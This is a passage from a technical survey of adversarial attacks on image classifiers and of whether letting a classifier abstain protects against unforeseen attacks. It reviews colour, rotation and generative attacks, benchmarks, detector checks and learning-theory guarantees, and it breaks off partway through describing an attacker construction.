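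Their own method has the network output an amount of *evidence* $e_k\ge0$ for each class. The probabilities are

$$\bar p_k=\frac{e_k+1}{\sum_j(e_j+1)}$$

With three classes and evidence of 17, 0 and 0, the class probabilities are 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05. With no evidence, each is one third. The model refuses to classify an input when the entropy of these probabilities is too high. During training, an attack finds the input change that most shifts the logarithms of $e_k+1$, where $e_k$ is the evidence for class $k$, and a penalty reduces that shift. If no logarithm moves by more than 0.1, no probability can rise by more than about 22% of its original value.

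CCAT trains a model's confidence to drop sharply near a clean picture, whereas this penalty is meant to keep it steady, which should avoid needless refusals after tiny changes. Sournac and colleagues report a better trade-off between robustness and uncertainty than earlier methods. Their main comparison uses AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks that searches for wrong answers but doesn't try to make them confident, so it doesn't include the kind of search that exposed CCAT's weakness.

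## Tests with colour changes, rotations and generated images

Most attacks used in testing stay within a norm limit, even when the defender expected a different norm. An attacker can instead turn a red car blue, tilt the photograph, or have a generative model draw a new car. People still see a car, so the right answer is the same, but the picture is far outside any limit researchers normally set. For example, moving a pure red pixel halfway round the colour wheel, to cyan, changes all three of its colour values by 1, the largest change possible, while a typical limit is 8/255, or about 0.03. Shifting a picture sideways by one pixel changes pixel values by the same amount wherever black borders on white.

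*Semantic adversarial examples* are images that an attacker has visibly changed, for example in colour or pose, so that the model misclassifies them even though their true label is the same. They are a hard test for a model that rejects unusual inputs, because the model may not detect them as unusual. A blue car, for instance, may share features with other blue objects in the training data, and the model may classify it as one of those with high confidence.

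Most studies of recoloured, rotated or generated images made the network answer every time and reported only its accuracy, so they give only indirect evidence about refusals. Their accuracy figures still limit how common confident mistakes could be. If an attack in one of these studies leaves a network 6% accurate, the network is wrong on 94% of the images the attack found. A confidence threshold can turn wrong answers into refusals but can't create new wrong answers, so the network would make confident mistakes on between 0 and 94% of those images, depending on confidences that the study did not report.

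### Colour shifts

People name objects by their shape more than by their colour. Hosseini and Poovendran (2018), in *Semantic Adversarial Examples*, based an attack on this. They describe each pixel by its hue (its position on the colour wheel), its saturation (how colourful it is) and its value (how bright it is). The attack shifts the hue of every pixel by one amount and the saturation by another, and leaves the brightness alone, so the shapes survive. It tries up to 1,000 random pairs of shifts, beginning with hue alone and gradually allowing larger changes in saturation, and stops at the first wrong answer. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10:

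| Network | Clean pictures | Colour-shifted pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 93.6% | 5.7% |
| Adversarial training (Mądry and colleagues) | 87.3% | 8.4% |
| Ordinary training plus random colour shifts | 89.9% | 69.1% |

The first shift, which changed only the hue, fooled the ordinary network on more than 14% of pictures. Adversarial training on norm-bounded changes gave almost no protection. Training on colour shifts gave a lot of protection, but it requires the designer to anticipate the attack, and Hosseini and Poovendran expect such a network to remain vulnerable to other semantic changes.

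None of these networks could abstain, and the study does not report how confident they were when wrong. An attacker facing a threshold would use all 1,000 trials and keep the most confident wrong answer. This search would be a useful test of a logit penalty because it uses no gradients, so gradient masking can't distort the result.

### Rotations and shifts

Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, allowed rotations of up to 30 degrees and shifts of up to about 10% of the picture's size, which is 3 pixels on CIFAR-10. The attacker has only three numbers to choose, so the team could try every combination of 31 angles, five horizontal shifts and five vertical ones, 775 in all. The table gives accuracy on clean pictures, under one random change, and under the worst change on the grid:

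| Training | CIFAR-10, clean | Random | Worst | ImageNet, clean | Random | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.6% | 60.9% | 2.8% | 76.0% | 63.4% | 31.4% |
| Adversarial, $\ell_\infty$ | 80.2% | 58.3% | 6.0% | – | – | – |
| Random rotations and shifts | 90.0% | 90.9% | 58.9% | 66.0% | 68.6% | 32.9% |
| Worst of ten random changes | 91.3% | 92.4% | 69.2% | 76.1% | 73.2% | 52.8% |

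Adversarial training barely helped on CIFAR-10 and did harm on MNIST, where it lowered accuracy under the worst change from an ordinary network's 26.0% to 1.2%. The loss of a picture's corners during rotation does not explain the errors, because ordinary networks still scored only 6.6% on CIFAR-10 and 15.4% on ImageNet when a black margin kept the whole picture in the frame.

Following gradients worked poorly for this attack. A 200-step gradient search left the ordinary CIFAR-10 network 62.7% accurate, while the worst of ten random guesses left it 20.1% accurate. The loss rises and falls many times as the angle changes, so the search gets stuck on low peaks. To test a model that refuses low-confidence inputs, an evaluator can run all 775 versions of each picture and record the highest confidence in any wrong class. For changes on the grid, this gives the exact failure rate at every threshold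 above one half, which no search inside a norm ball can do for a deep network.

Engstrom and colleagues required their networks to classify every picture and did not report the networks' confidence. The warm-up for the bird-or-bicycle contest used a similar grid but let networks abstain. The undefended network trained on ImageNet made few mistakes there, but the one trained only on birds and bicycles got about half of its answers wrong. Confidence can therefore stay high on rotated pictures, at least in a network trained on little data.

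Engstrom and colleagues also combined rotations and shifts with small $\ell_\infty$ changes, and found that the resulting drops in accuracy roughly added up. This suggests that if a rotation produces a wrong answer with confidence below the threshold, an attacker can probably raise the confidence above it by also changing the pixels slightly.

### Pictures generated from scratch

An attacker with a generative model doesn't need an original picture at all. Song, Kushman and colleagues (2018), in *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models*, trained a generator $g(z,y)$ that turns a list of $m$ random numbers $z$ and a class $y$ into a picture of that class. The attack then searches for numbers that produce a picture of $y$ which the attacked network takes for some wrong class $t$. It minimises

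$$-\log p_t(g(z,y))+\frac{\lambda_1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^m\max\big(|z_i-z_i^0|-\epsilon,\,0\big)-\lambda_2\log c_y(g(z,y))$$

Here $p_t$ is the attacked network's probability for the wrong class, so minimising the first term raises the network's confidence in that class. The middle term keeps $z$ near a random starting point $z^0$, because the search might otherwise produce the same picture every time. The last term keeps the picture looking like the intended class $y$, using the probability $c_y$ that a separate classifier assigns to that class.

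Five people labelled each picture and could answer that it showed none of the classes. The majority answer counted as the true class. In a trial on genuine MNIST digits, the majority was right 99.6% of the time.

Song and colleagues first attacked two MNIST networks with certified defences. The stronger certificate guaranteed that changes of up to 0.1 per pixel could cause errors on at most 5.8% of digits. They generated 1,000 pictures for each digit, all of which the network misread, and people recognised the intended digit in 88.8% of them. The certificate remains valid because it doesn't cover newly generated pictures. Against adversarially trained networks, 85.2% of the generated pictures succeeded on MNIST, 84.2% on house numbers and 91.1% on a task of sorting faces by gender. These rates are shares of the pictures the attacker made, so they don't measure how often an ordinary generated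 picture would fool the network.

The networks could not abstain, and the study does not report how confident they were in their mistakes. But the attack keeps favouring inputs that produce higher confidence in the wrong class, much as MaxConfidence does, so many of these mistakes would probably pass a confidence threshold.

The generated pictures looked somewhat artificial. When people saw a generated digit beside a genuine one, they picked out the generated one about 77% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. When norm-bounded attacks were made strong enough to succeed about as often, people picked them out 88% to 93% of the time. Song and colleagues suggest developing methods to detect such a change in the inputs, but they did not test one. Generators have become much better since 2018, so a detector that relied on visible flaws would now find fewer of them.

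### Attacks left out of training

Each study above tests one kind of change. A designer who reads the study can train on that change, so a fairer test of unanticipated attacks uses many kinds and forbids training on any of them. Kang and colleagues announced such a test in August 2019. In the first version of their benchmark, ImageNet-UA, training against large $\ell_\infty$ changes weakened networks against six other attacks. Training against $\ell_\infty$ and $\ell_2$ changes together scored 50.9, almost the same as the 50.7 for training against $\ell_2$ alone.

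In a revised version from 2023, Kang and colleagues provide 19 attacks, 18 of them new. Each attack is a function $A(x,\delta)$ that alters the picture $x$ according to a set of controls $\delta$. In the wood attack, for example, the controls shape a pattern of rings like the grain in timber, which the attack lays over the picture. PGD then adjusts the controls within a limit to do the most damage. The score averages a network's accuracy over eight core attacks, and designers may tune their defences on the other eleven:

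$$\mathrm{UA2}=\frac18\sum_{A}\mathrm{Acc}(A,\epsilon_A)$$

Some of the other core attacks add snowflakes, coloured polygons or a woven noise pattern to the picture. The rest warp it, make it blocky, shift its colour channels in bars, or alter it within the JPEG compression format. A study with human viewers checked that the pictures kept their meaning at the attack strength used for the score.

| Network | Clean | $\ell_\infty$, 4/255 | UA2 |
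|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ordinary training | 76.1% | 0.0% | 1.6% |
| ResNet-50 with CutMix | 78.6% | 0.5% | 6.1% |
| ResNet-50, trained on $\ell_\infty$ attacks | 54.5% | 38.9% | 10.0% |
| ResNet-50, trained on $\ell_2$ attacks | 56.1% | 34.1% | 13.9% |
| ConvNeXt-V2-large, no attacks in training | 87.3% | 0.0% | 19.2% |
| ViT-base, trained on $\ell_\infty$ attacks | 76.8% | 57.1% | 25.8% |
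| DINOv2 ViT-large, no attacks in training | 86.1% | 15.3% | 27.7% |

CutMix is a generic treatment that pastes part of one training picture into another. ConvNeXt-V2 and DINOv2 are larger, more modern networks that also learned from unlabelled pictures. Neither network trained on any attack, yet both beat the adversarially trained ResNet-50s on the unforeseen attacks, and ConvNeXt-V2 did so with no resistance to $\ell_\infty$ changes. Size does not fully explain the results, because at 198 million parameters, ConvNeXt-V2 scored 19.1%, while the previous version, which lacked the unlabelled training and a new normalisation layer, scored 10.6%.

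Generic methods can also improve the results of adversarial training. On CIFAR-10, PixMix, another way of mixing pictures into the training data, scored 15.0% alone. Training on $\ell_\infty$ changes of up to 4/255 scored 37.3%, and combining the two scored 45.1%, with slightly higher accuracy on clean pictures. Goodfellow had hoped that indirect methods would produce such results.

Accuracy is still low in absolute terms, and averaging over the eight attacks hides the worst results. DINOv2 was 46.2% accurate under the polygon attack but 14.2% under snow, so an attacker who could choose among the eight would reduce its accuracy to 14.2% or less. ConvNeXt-V2-large scored zero under the JPEG attack. The benchmark measures only accuracy, so a model that refused to classify any attacked picture would also score zero. The results show which networks make fewer mistakes, but not how confident the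 networks are when they make them.

### Anticipating more instead of refusing

A designer who doesn't want the model to refuse can try to train on a broader set of changes. Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, aimed for every change too small for people to notice. No formula defines that set, so they approximated it with LPIPS, a distance based on how differently a neural network responds to two pictures:

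1. Run each picture through the network and keep the outputs of every layer.
2. At each position in a layer, rescale the outputs so that their squares sum to one.
3. Divide each layer's outputs by the square root of its width times its height, so that large layers don't dominate.
4. Join all the layers into one long list $\phi(x)$, and take the straight-line distance between the two lists:

$$d(x_1,x_2)=\lVert\phi(x_1)-\phi(x_2)\rVert_2$$

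The attack looks for the altered picture $\tilde x$ that gives some wrong class the largest lead over the true class, with a penalty for going beyond a distance of $\epsilon$:

$$\max_{\tilde x}\ \Big[\max_{i\neq y}z_i(\tilde x)-z_y(\tilde x)-\lambda\max\big(0,\ d(x,\tilde x)-\epsilon\big)\Big]$$

*Perceptual adversarial training* trains the network on images produced by a faster version of this attack. Laidlaw and colleagues tested it on a hundred ImageNet classes, and counted an image as correct only if the network classified it correctly under all five test attacks, which were $\ell_\infty$ and $\ell_2$ changes, JPEG changes, small warps and recolouring. Accuracy was 0.5% after $\ell_\infty$ training, 12.3% after $\ell_2$ training and 32.5% after perceptual training, which used none of the five attacks.

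This is a large gain, but at least one of the attacks still succeeded on more than two thirds of the pictures. The perceptual attack itself was more effective, reducing even the most robust network in the study to 2.4% accuracy. The networks could not abstain. Laidlaw and colleagues contrast their method with CCAT, which protects against unseen attacks only by rejecting some inputs, but they did not measure whether a confidence threshold could catch the remaining errors.

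The broader set still excludes most semantic adversarial examples, because people notice them. This may explain why perceptual training gained less on ImageNet-UA, where rings of wood grain and coloured polygons are easy to see. On a hundred-class version of that benchmark, Kang and colleagues measured scores of 26.2% for perceptual training and 22.6% for the best norm-based training. Adding variation regularisation raised the score to 29.5%.

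Designers can also add specific visible changes to the set. *Towards Compositional Adversarial Robustness* (2022) extends adversarial training to combinations of hue, saturation, brightness, contrast and rotation. This covers much of what the colour and rotation attacks use, but only because the designers included those changes. The method also uses gradients to find the worst rotation angle, which Engstrom and colleagues found unreliable.

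### Photographs that nobody altered

Many ordinary photographs already fool networks, so attackers may not need to make their own images. Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019) collected two sets of such photographs in *Natural Adversarial Examples*. For ImageNet-A, they downloaded photographs of 200 ImageNet classes from public websites and ran two ResNet-50 networks on ten crops of each. They discarded a photograph if either network recognised any crop or gave the right class a probability above 15%. From the rest, they selected by hand 7,500 clear pictures, each of a single object. Of 81,413 dragonfly photographs, 8,925 passed the automatic filter, so an attacker could have used about one in nine.

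People can identify about 90% of the pictures in ImageNet-A. A newly trained ResNet-50 identified 2.2%, and other designs also failed, though less completely. The best result in the study was 28.2%, from a large vision transformer. Generic treatments of the training data helped a little:

| Training of the ResNet-50 | Accuracy on ImageNet-A |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2.2% |
| Adversarial | 1.7% |
| AugMix | 3.8% |
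| Mixup | 6.6% |
| CutMix | 7.3% |
| Ten times more labelled pictures | 11.4% |

Hendrycks and colleagues let networks abstain on these photographs. They ranked each network's answers by confidence and measured accuracy on the most confident 10%, 20% and so on, and *Robustness properties of Facebook's ResNeXt WSL models* (2019) applied the same measure to networks trained on far more data. Abstaining could help a weak network only a little. The ResNet-50 was right on about 163 of the 7,500 photographs. If it answered only the 750 on which it was most confident, at least 587 of those answers, or 78%, would still be wrong, even if its confidence ranked every right answer above every wrong one.

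*Err on the Side of Texture* (2024) describes networks as confidently wrong on ImageNet-A, and suggests that its pictures contain textures the networks associate with another class. A confidence threshold set on ordinary photographs might therefore fail to refuse many of them. The dataset's filter did not guarantee this confidence, since it only required the right class to have a probability of at most 15%. The rest could go to one wrong class or be spread over many.

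ImageNet-O tests confidence directly, using 2,000 photographs of things outside ImageNet's usual thousand classes. The only right response is to refuse to classify them. Hendrycks and colleagues chose photographs that a ResNet-50 classified with high confidence, then tested whether other networks gave them lower confidence. They used the area under the precision-recall curve, which measures how well a score picks out the unfamiliar pictures from a mixture. The area is 100% for a perfect score and 16.7% for a useless one, which is the share of unfamiliar pictures in the mixture.

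DenseNet-121, which was not used to choose the photographs, reached 16.1% using its top probability, so its confidence was useless for this purpose. A ResNet-152 reached 18.0% and the large vision transformer 24.8%. Using the top logit instead of the top probability made almost no difference, and a separately trained confidence output reached only 14.3%.

Hendrycks and colleagues also report that the data treatments hardly helped on ImageNet-O. This counts against the hypothesis that generic regularisation makes strange inputs look unusual. The treatments might do better on unfamiliar pictures in general, because these photographs are a selected worst case, but an attacker would also select inputs that the model handles badly.

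### Diffusion models and a second opinion

Newer attacks use diffusion models, which generate pictures by removing noise step by step, to alter a photograph's content instead of its pixels. Their designers often describe the results as indistinguishable from real photographs. To check this, Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues (2025), in *SCOOTER*, asked 346 people to rate pictures from −2 (definitely modified) to +2 (definitely real). They tested three diffusion attacks and three colour attacks, including Hosseini and Poovendran's, on 2,966 ImageNet photographs. The attacks targeted a ResNet-50 adversarially trained on $\ell_\infty$ changes of up to 4/255.

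People noticed all six alterations. Genuine photographs had average ratings between 0.59 and 1.03, and altered ones between −1.69 and −0.52. The raters judged whether a picture looked modified, not what it showed. A network still makes a mistake if it labels a visibly altered picture of a lizard as something else, and there may be nobody watching to notice the alteration.

The target network could not abstain, and the study does not report its confidence. But Fazlija and colleagues also had GPT-4o, a model that handles both text and pictures, rate every picture on the same scale. This amounts to a test of a refusal rule in which a second model decides what looks unusual. The final column multiplies the share of photographs on which the attack fooled the network by the share of those that GPT-4o did not rate as modified:

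| Attack | Fooled the network | Average human rating | Flagged by GPT-4o | Fooled and not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hue and saturation shift | 14.2% | −1.06 | 89.1% | 1.5% |
| cAdv (recolouring) | 30.8% | −1.67 | 90.2% | 3.0% |
| NCF (recolouring) | 92.2% | −1.69 | 94.7% | 4.9% |
| DiffAttack (diffusion) | 45.2% | −1.39 | 88.7% | 5.1% |
| AdvPP (diffusion) | 8.1% | −0.52 | 29.5% | 5.7% |
| ACA (diffusion) | 42.8% | −1.16 | 61.4% | 16.5% |

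GPT-4o rated 95.8% of the genuine photographs as real, so a rule that refused every image it rated as modified would have refused at most 4.2% of ordinary inputs. Under the strongest attack, the rule would have reduced errors from 92.2% of photographs to 4.9%. The check cost only about $0.0017 per picture in mid-2025. Much stronger models have since appeared and may do better on the two attacks that GPT-4o often missed.

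These figures are the most favourable evidence here that unanticipated attacks can look unusual, since nobody had tuned GPT-4o to detect these six. But none of the attacks was designed to evade it. An informed attacker would try many altered versions of a photograph and submit one that fools the network and looks genuine to GPT-4o. The ten detectors that Carlini and Wagner tested also seemed much more effective before anyone attacked them directly.

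### Which scores notice these inputs

Confidence is high on ImageNet-O photographs because they were selected for it, and on rotated pictures it depends on the network. For colour shifts and generated pictures, it can be roughly predicted from how the attack searches. Lorenz and colleagues found that thresholding the top probability often catches attacks that stop just past a class boundary but misses those that go further. The colour attack stops as soon as the network misclassifies the picture, so a threshold would probably catch a fair share of its pictures. It would probably catch fewer from the generator attack, which keeps increasing the wrong class's probability. An attacker can easily change when a search stops, so a threshold that catches the published colour attack may miss a later version.

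Disagreement between networks looks more promising. Song and colleagues took generated digits that fooled one adversarially trained network every time and showed them to five other networks, which classified 77% to 95% of them correctly. The members of an ensemble containing all six would therefore usually have disagreed. When the attack could also add noise of up to 0.3 per pixel, the other networks classified 63% to 85% correctly. An attacker who knew about the ensemble would search for images that fool all of its members.

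A single network can also give different answers to altered copies of the same input. Engstrom and colleagues ran a network on several randomly rotated and shifted copies of each input and took the most common answer. Together with training on the worst of ten changes, this raised accuracy under the worst rotation or shift to 82% on CIFAR-10 and 56% on ImageNet. They used the votes only to choose an answer, but a model could also refuse to answer when the votes are split. Ordinary CIFAR-10 networks were right on 61% of randomly changed pictures but only 3% of the worst-changed ones. For many pictures, then, the rotations and shifts that cause errors must be fairly rare, and copies changed slightly differently would often get a different answer.

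Scores based on distance from ordinary pictures may do worst of all on recoloured photographs. Fazlija and colleagues compared altered and genuine photographs using the features of DINOv2, and counted an altered picture as typical if it lay as close to some genuine photograph as that photograph's nearest neighbours did. Between 95.8% and 99.9% of the altered pictures were typical in this sense. The figure was highest for NCF, the attack that people found most obvious. The comparison is somewhat unfair to distance scores, because the genuine photographs included the originals of the altered ones, which a deployed detector would not have. Still, spreading unrealistic red across a whole picture hardly moved it in a feature space that many vision systems use, probably because such features are meant to ignore colour and capture what the picture shows.

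## What can be guaranteed against arbitrary inputs

The result of every attack test described so far depends on how well the tester searched for attacks, and the guarantees for thresholds hold only for inputs that resemble the held-out data. Some theorems cover inputs that an attacker chooses. One bounds how much a model can gain from being allowed to refuse. Others guarantee few mistakes and few needless refusals whatever the attacker sends, but they rest on assumptions that few deployed networks meet.

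### Turning a detector into a classifier

Refusing looks easier than classifying, because a model that notices something wrong with a picture need not work out what the picture shows. Tramèr (2022), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved that the difference is small. Suppose a model $g$ that may refuse has a robust error with rejection of $\beta$ against changes of up to $\epsilon$. We can measure the change by any distance $d$ for which a detour through a third point is never shorter than the direct route. Then we can build an ordinary classifier, which never refuses, with an error rate of at most $\beta$ against changes of up to $\epsilon/2$. Given a picture $\hat x$ that an attacker may have altered, it works as follows:

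1. Run $g$ on $\hat x$. If $g$ gives a label, return it.
2. If $g$ refuses, search the points within $\epsilon/2$ of $\hat x$ for one that $g$ accepts, and return $g$'s label for that point. If there is none, guess.

To prove that this works, take an original picture $x$ that $g$ handles safely. This means that $g$ labels $x$ correctly and, for every point within $\epsilon$ of $x$, either gives the right label or refuses. The attacker moves $x$ to $\hat x$, at most $\epsilon/2$ away. If $g$ answers at $\hat x$, the answer is right, since $\hat x$ is within $\epsilon$ of $x$. If $g$ refuses, the search must find something, because $x$ itself lies within $\epsilon/2$ of $\hat x$ and $g$ accepts it. The search may return some other point $x'$, but

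$$d(x,x')\le d(x,\hat x)+d(\hat x,x')\le\frac{\epsilon}{2}+\frac{\epsilon}{2}=\epsilon$$

so $g$'s label there is right too. Every picture that $g$ handles safely at $\epsilon$ is therefore one that the new classifier gets right at $\epsilon/2$. The same argument applies to error-correcting codes, where a code that can detect a certain number of errors can correct half as many.

Tramèr also proved the converse. A classifier that withstands changes of up to $\epsilon/2$ can withstand changes of up to $\epsilon$ if it refuses every input that lies within $\epsilon/2$ of a point it would label differently. This is the consistency check of Chen and colleagues with a perfect search and a radius of $\epsilon/2$. With unlimited computing time, then, letting a model refuse exactly doubles the largest change it can withstand.

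### Checking published detectors

The constructed classifier is far too slow to use, because step 2 requires an exhaustive neighbourhood search on a deep network. Tramèr instead uses it to judge whether claims about detectors are believable. It needs no more training data than the detector, and he cites evidence that robust classifiers are limited by data rather than computing time. A claim about a detector at $\epsilon$ should therefore surprise us about as much as the same claim about a classifier at $\epsilon/2$, and researchers have tested classifiers much more thoroughly.

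He applied this check to 14 published detectors. The results of 12 implied classifiers far better than the best ones known at the time. The table gives five of the claims, as one minus the robust error with rejection, next to the accuracy of the best classifier against changes half as large:

| Claim | Accuracy claimed | Best classifier at half the limit |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, $\ell_2$ changes up to 4.2 | at least 99% | 72% |
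| CIFAR-10, $\ell_2$ up to 2.9 | at least 75% | 30% |
| CIFAR-10, $\ell_\infty$ up to 20/255 | at least 81% | 59% |
| CIFAR-10, $\ell_\infty$ up to 8/255 | at least 66% | 79% |
| ImageNet, $\ell_\infty$ up to 10/255 | at least 76% | 30% |

Only the fourth claim is unsurprising. In most of the papers, the detectors had been tested against fixed attacks, and stronger attacks, including those in Carlini and Wagner's study of ten detectors, broke many of them. Even a test with adaptive attacks could be badly flawed. One team reported good detection on MNIST for $\ell_2$ changes of up to 8.9, which is more than the average distance between a digit and the nearest digit of another class. An attacker allowed changes that large can usually replace the digit with a genuine example of a different one.

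Results for defences with mathematical proofs closely match the theorem. A certified classifier reached 39% on CIFAR-10 at 4/255, which implies a slow detector with 39% at 8/255, and a practical certified detector reached 37% at 8/255. The result for Chen and colleagues' consistency check is also plausible under the theorem. Its 57.1% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 implies a classifier with 57.1% at 4/255, well below the 79% in the table.

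Even with the reduction, a detector that fails the check may be a real breakthrough, although Tramèr thinks a flawed test is more likely. There may also be tasks where a fast detector exists but every robust classifier is slow. The 2025 paper *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?* uses encryption to construct artificial tasks on which an attacker can beat every defence within a given training budget, unless the defence does extra computation after seeing the input. These tasks are exceptions to Tramèr's assumption that extra computing time helps little. Nobody has found the same effect on photographs, but the result weakens the argument that a detector's claimed robustness is probably wrong if it implies an excellent slow classifier.

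The theorem also compares the best possible models of each kind, so it doesn't limit how much a threshold can help a particular network. Almost all of CCAT's protection, for example, comes from refusing to classify inputs. Finally, the proof works only if changes to an input are measured by a distance that obeys the triangle inequality. Adversarial patches are usually measured by the number of neighbouring pixels they cover, which doesn't obey it, and a picture from a generative model has no original to measure from.

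### Looking at the test inputs first

Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Perturbations*, let the attacker send anything at all. A guarantee seems impossible in that case, because nobody can know the labels of inputs far from the training data, and an attacker who finds one mistake can send it repeatedly. Refusing takes care of the distant inputs. To deal with repetition, the learner looks at the whole batch of unlabelled test inputs before it decides what to refuse, since a repeated mistake then shows up as a cluster. The guarantee assumes that:

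- one function $f$, from a class that the learner knows, gives the right label for every input, including the attacker's;
- the $n$ labelled training inputs are independent draws from one distribution, and so are the $n$ test inputs until the attacker replaces as many as they like;
- the learner can find the function in the class that makes the fewest mistakes on any labelled dataset.

The attacker may know everything, including the trained classifier. The bound depends on the class's *VC dimension* $d$, the largest number of inputs that functions in the class can label in every possible way. For example, $d=2$ for intervals on a line, which label points inside them 1 and all others 0. An interval can pick out any subset of two points, but it can't contain the outer two of three points without the middle one.

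The algorithm, Rejectron, has three steps:

1. Train a classifier $h$ that makes no mistakes on the training examples.
2. Find a classifier $c$ in the class that agrees with $h$ on every training input and disagrees with it on as many accepted test inputs as possible.
3. If they disagree on more than a share $\epsilon$ of the test inputs, refuse every input on which they disagree and return to step 2. Otherwise stop.

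Step 2 is an ordinary training problem on an artificial dataset. The dataset contains each accepted test input once, with the opposite of $h$'s label, and each training example $n+1$ times, so that $c$ makes more errors by getting one training example wrong than by getting every accepted test input wrong.

The limit on mistakes follows because $f$ is itself a candidate for $c$. If $h$ were wrong on more than a share $\epsilon$ of the test inputs, $f$ would disagree with it on all of those while agreeing on the training data, so the algorithm could not have stopped. Refusals of ordinary inputs are rare because the algorithm never refuses a training input. It builds its rule from at most $1/\epsilon$ simple classifiers, and such a rule is unlikely to spare every training input and still refuse many others from the same distribution. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the share of the original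 test inputs that it would refuse is at most

$$\frac1n\left(\frac{2d}{\epsilon}\log_2 2n+\log_2\frac1\delta\right)$$

With 10,000 examples, $d=2$ and $\delta=0.05$, a designer who allows 1% mistakes may have to accept a refusal rate of up to 57%. Setting the two limits equal gives about 7.6% for each, or 0.9% with a million examples. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that for some classes no learner can do better than order $\sqrt{d/n}$, while ordinary learning without an attacker achieves about $d/n$.

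As an example with intervals, suppose the training inputs are the integers from 1 to 10, all labelled 0, so the classifier $h$ labels everything 0. The true interval runs from 6.2 to 6.9, and the attacker knows it. Four ordinary test inputs arrive at 1.4, 3.7, 5.2 and 8.9, and the attacker adds six between 6.3 and 6.8. Let $\epsilon$ be 0.2. A candidate $c$ must avoid every training input, so it must lie between two neighbouring training inputs or beyond the ends. The interval from 6.3 to 6.8 contains six of the ten test inputs, so the algorithm refuses everything inside it. No remaining candidate contains more than one test input, a share of 0.1, which is below $\epsilon$, so the algorithm stops. It refused all six of the attacker's inputs and answered the other four correctly.

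If the attacker had spread the inputs out, one per gap, the algorithm would not have refused any of them. But the true interval fits into only one gap, so the algorithm would have made at most one mistake. A learner that sees its inputs one at a time can't tell the gap between 6 and 7 from any other, so it has to refuse in every gap or risk repeating the same mistake as many times as the attacker likes.

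Goldwasser and colleagues tested a simplified version of their method on handwritten letters. For each of eight letters, their attacker found one misread example and sent 3,000 nearly identical copies of it. SelectiveNet, a network trained to refuse some inputs, got these copies wrong, although its error rate was only 0.81% when half of the test letters were unfamiliar capitals. A second classifier, trained to tell the test batch from the training data, kept both mistakes and refusals low.

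The guarantee weakens quickly if no function in the class is perfect. If the best function has an error rate of $\eta$ on both the training and test distributions, no learner can guarantee that its error rate and refusal rate will both be below $\sqrt{\eta/8}$. For example, when $\eta$ is 2%, this bound is 5%.

### Making the search cheaper

Finding the function with the fewest mistakes on an arbitrary dataset can take impractically long, even for simple classes. *Efficient Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (Kalai and Kanade, 2021) replaced this requirement with a weaker one. Its algorithm, Slice-and-Dice, starts with the inputs that the original classifier labels 0. It gives the test inputs among them the artificial label 1, keeps the true labels of the training inputs, and trains a new classifier that must almost never label a true 0 from the training data as 1. The algorithm refuses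 to classify any of these inputs that the new classifier labels 1, and repeats the process until it finds few more to refuse. It then does the same for the inputs that the original classifier labels 1, with the labels swapped. The true function meets the requirement and identifies exactly the test inputs that the original classifier got wrong, so the search can succeed as long as many mistakes remain.

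This needs only a learner that can avoid one kind of error, and Kalai and Kanade proved that no weaker learner is enough. Some problems remain hard. For example, rules of the form "all of these features are present" are easy to learn without an attacker, but an efficient method for learning them with arbitrary test inputs would also solve a problem about combinations of such rules that has been open since 1984.

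In *Towards optimally abstaining from prediction with OOD test examples* (2021), they charged a fixed cost $\alpha$ for each refusal, as Chow's rule does. Their learner chooses its refusals to minimise the worst average loss that any function consistent with the training data could cause. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the loss is at most

$$\alpha\times(\text{share of test inputs altered})+\frac{2d\log_2 2n+\log_2(1/\delta)}{n}$$

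With the same 10,000 examples, the second term is 0.6%. If a refusal counts as a tenth of a mistake and the attacker alters 30% of the inputs, the average loss is at most 3.6%. This is consistent with the $\sqrt{d/n}$ limit, which applies when the learner must keep mistakes on test inputs low and, separately, refusals of ordinary inputs low.

### Inputs that arrive one at a time

Many systems have to respond to each input before they see the next. Goel, Hanneke and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention*, studied a stream of $T$ inputs. In each round the attacker either lets an ordinary input through or injects one of their own. The learner answers or refuses, and then sees the true label, but never finds out which inputs the attacker injected. Refusing an injected input is free, so the total error is

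$$\sum_{t=1}^T\mathbb{1}[\hat y_t\notin\{y_t,\bot\}]+\sum_{t=1}^T\mathbb{1}[\hat y_t=\bot\text{ and input }t\text{ is ordinary}]$$

Suppose the label is 1 for numbers at or above some unknown point and 0 below it. If the learner must always answer, an attacker can cause unlimited mistakes by sending numbers from the gap between the highest 0 and the lowest 1 seen so far. A learner that refuses to answer inside the gap never makes a mistake. Injected numbers can only narrow the gap, so an ordinary input can land there only if it would be the new highest 0 or lowest 1 among the ordinary inputs. The chance of this is at most $2/n$ for the $n$th ordinary input. The expected number of refusals over $T$ ordinary inputs is therefore at most about $2\ln T$, or 28 in a million.

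For intervals, the same cautious rule refuses nearly every input, because until a 1 has appeared, any new number might lie inside a tiny interval. Goel and colleagues found a better rule for cases where the distribution of ordinary inputs is known. The learner measures its remaining uncertainty by the probability that $k$ random ordinary inputs could take every combination of labels, given the labels so far. For each new input, it calculates how much of this uncertainty would remain if the label were 0 and if it were 1. If at least 60% would remain either way, it refuses. Otherwise it predicts the label that would leave more, so any mistake removes at least 40% of the uncertainty. When little uncertainty is left, it switches to a smaller $k$.

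For every class of VC dimension $d$, the expected number of mistakes over $T$ inputs is at most $d^2\ln T$, and the expected number of ordinary inputs refused is at most $6d$. With $d=2$ and a million inputs, these bounds are about 55 mistakes and 12 refusals, even if the attacker injected most of the stream.

Without knowing the distribution, they could manage a total error of about $\sqrt T$, apart from logarithmic factors, and only for classes of VC dimension 1 and for rectangles. Edelman and Goel (2026), in *Reliable Abstention under Adversarial Injections*, showed in February that this gap is real. They constructed a class of VC dimension 1 for which every learner has an expected total error of order $\sqrt T$. With a million inputs, their attacker works roughly like this:

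1. Divide the stream into 1,000 blocks of 1,000 inputs. In each block, draw the inputs at random from a fresh set of 1,000, exactly one of which has the label 1.
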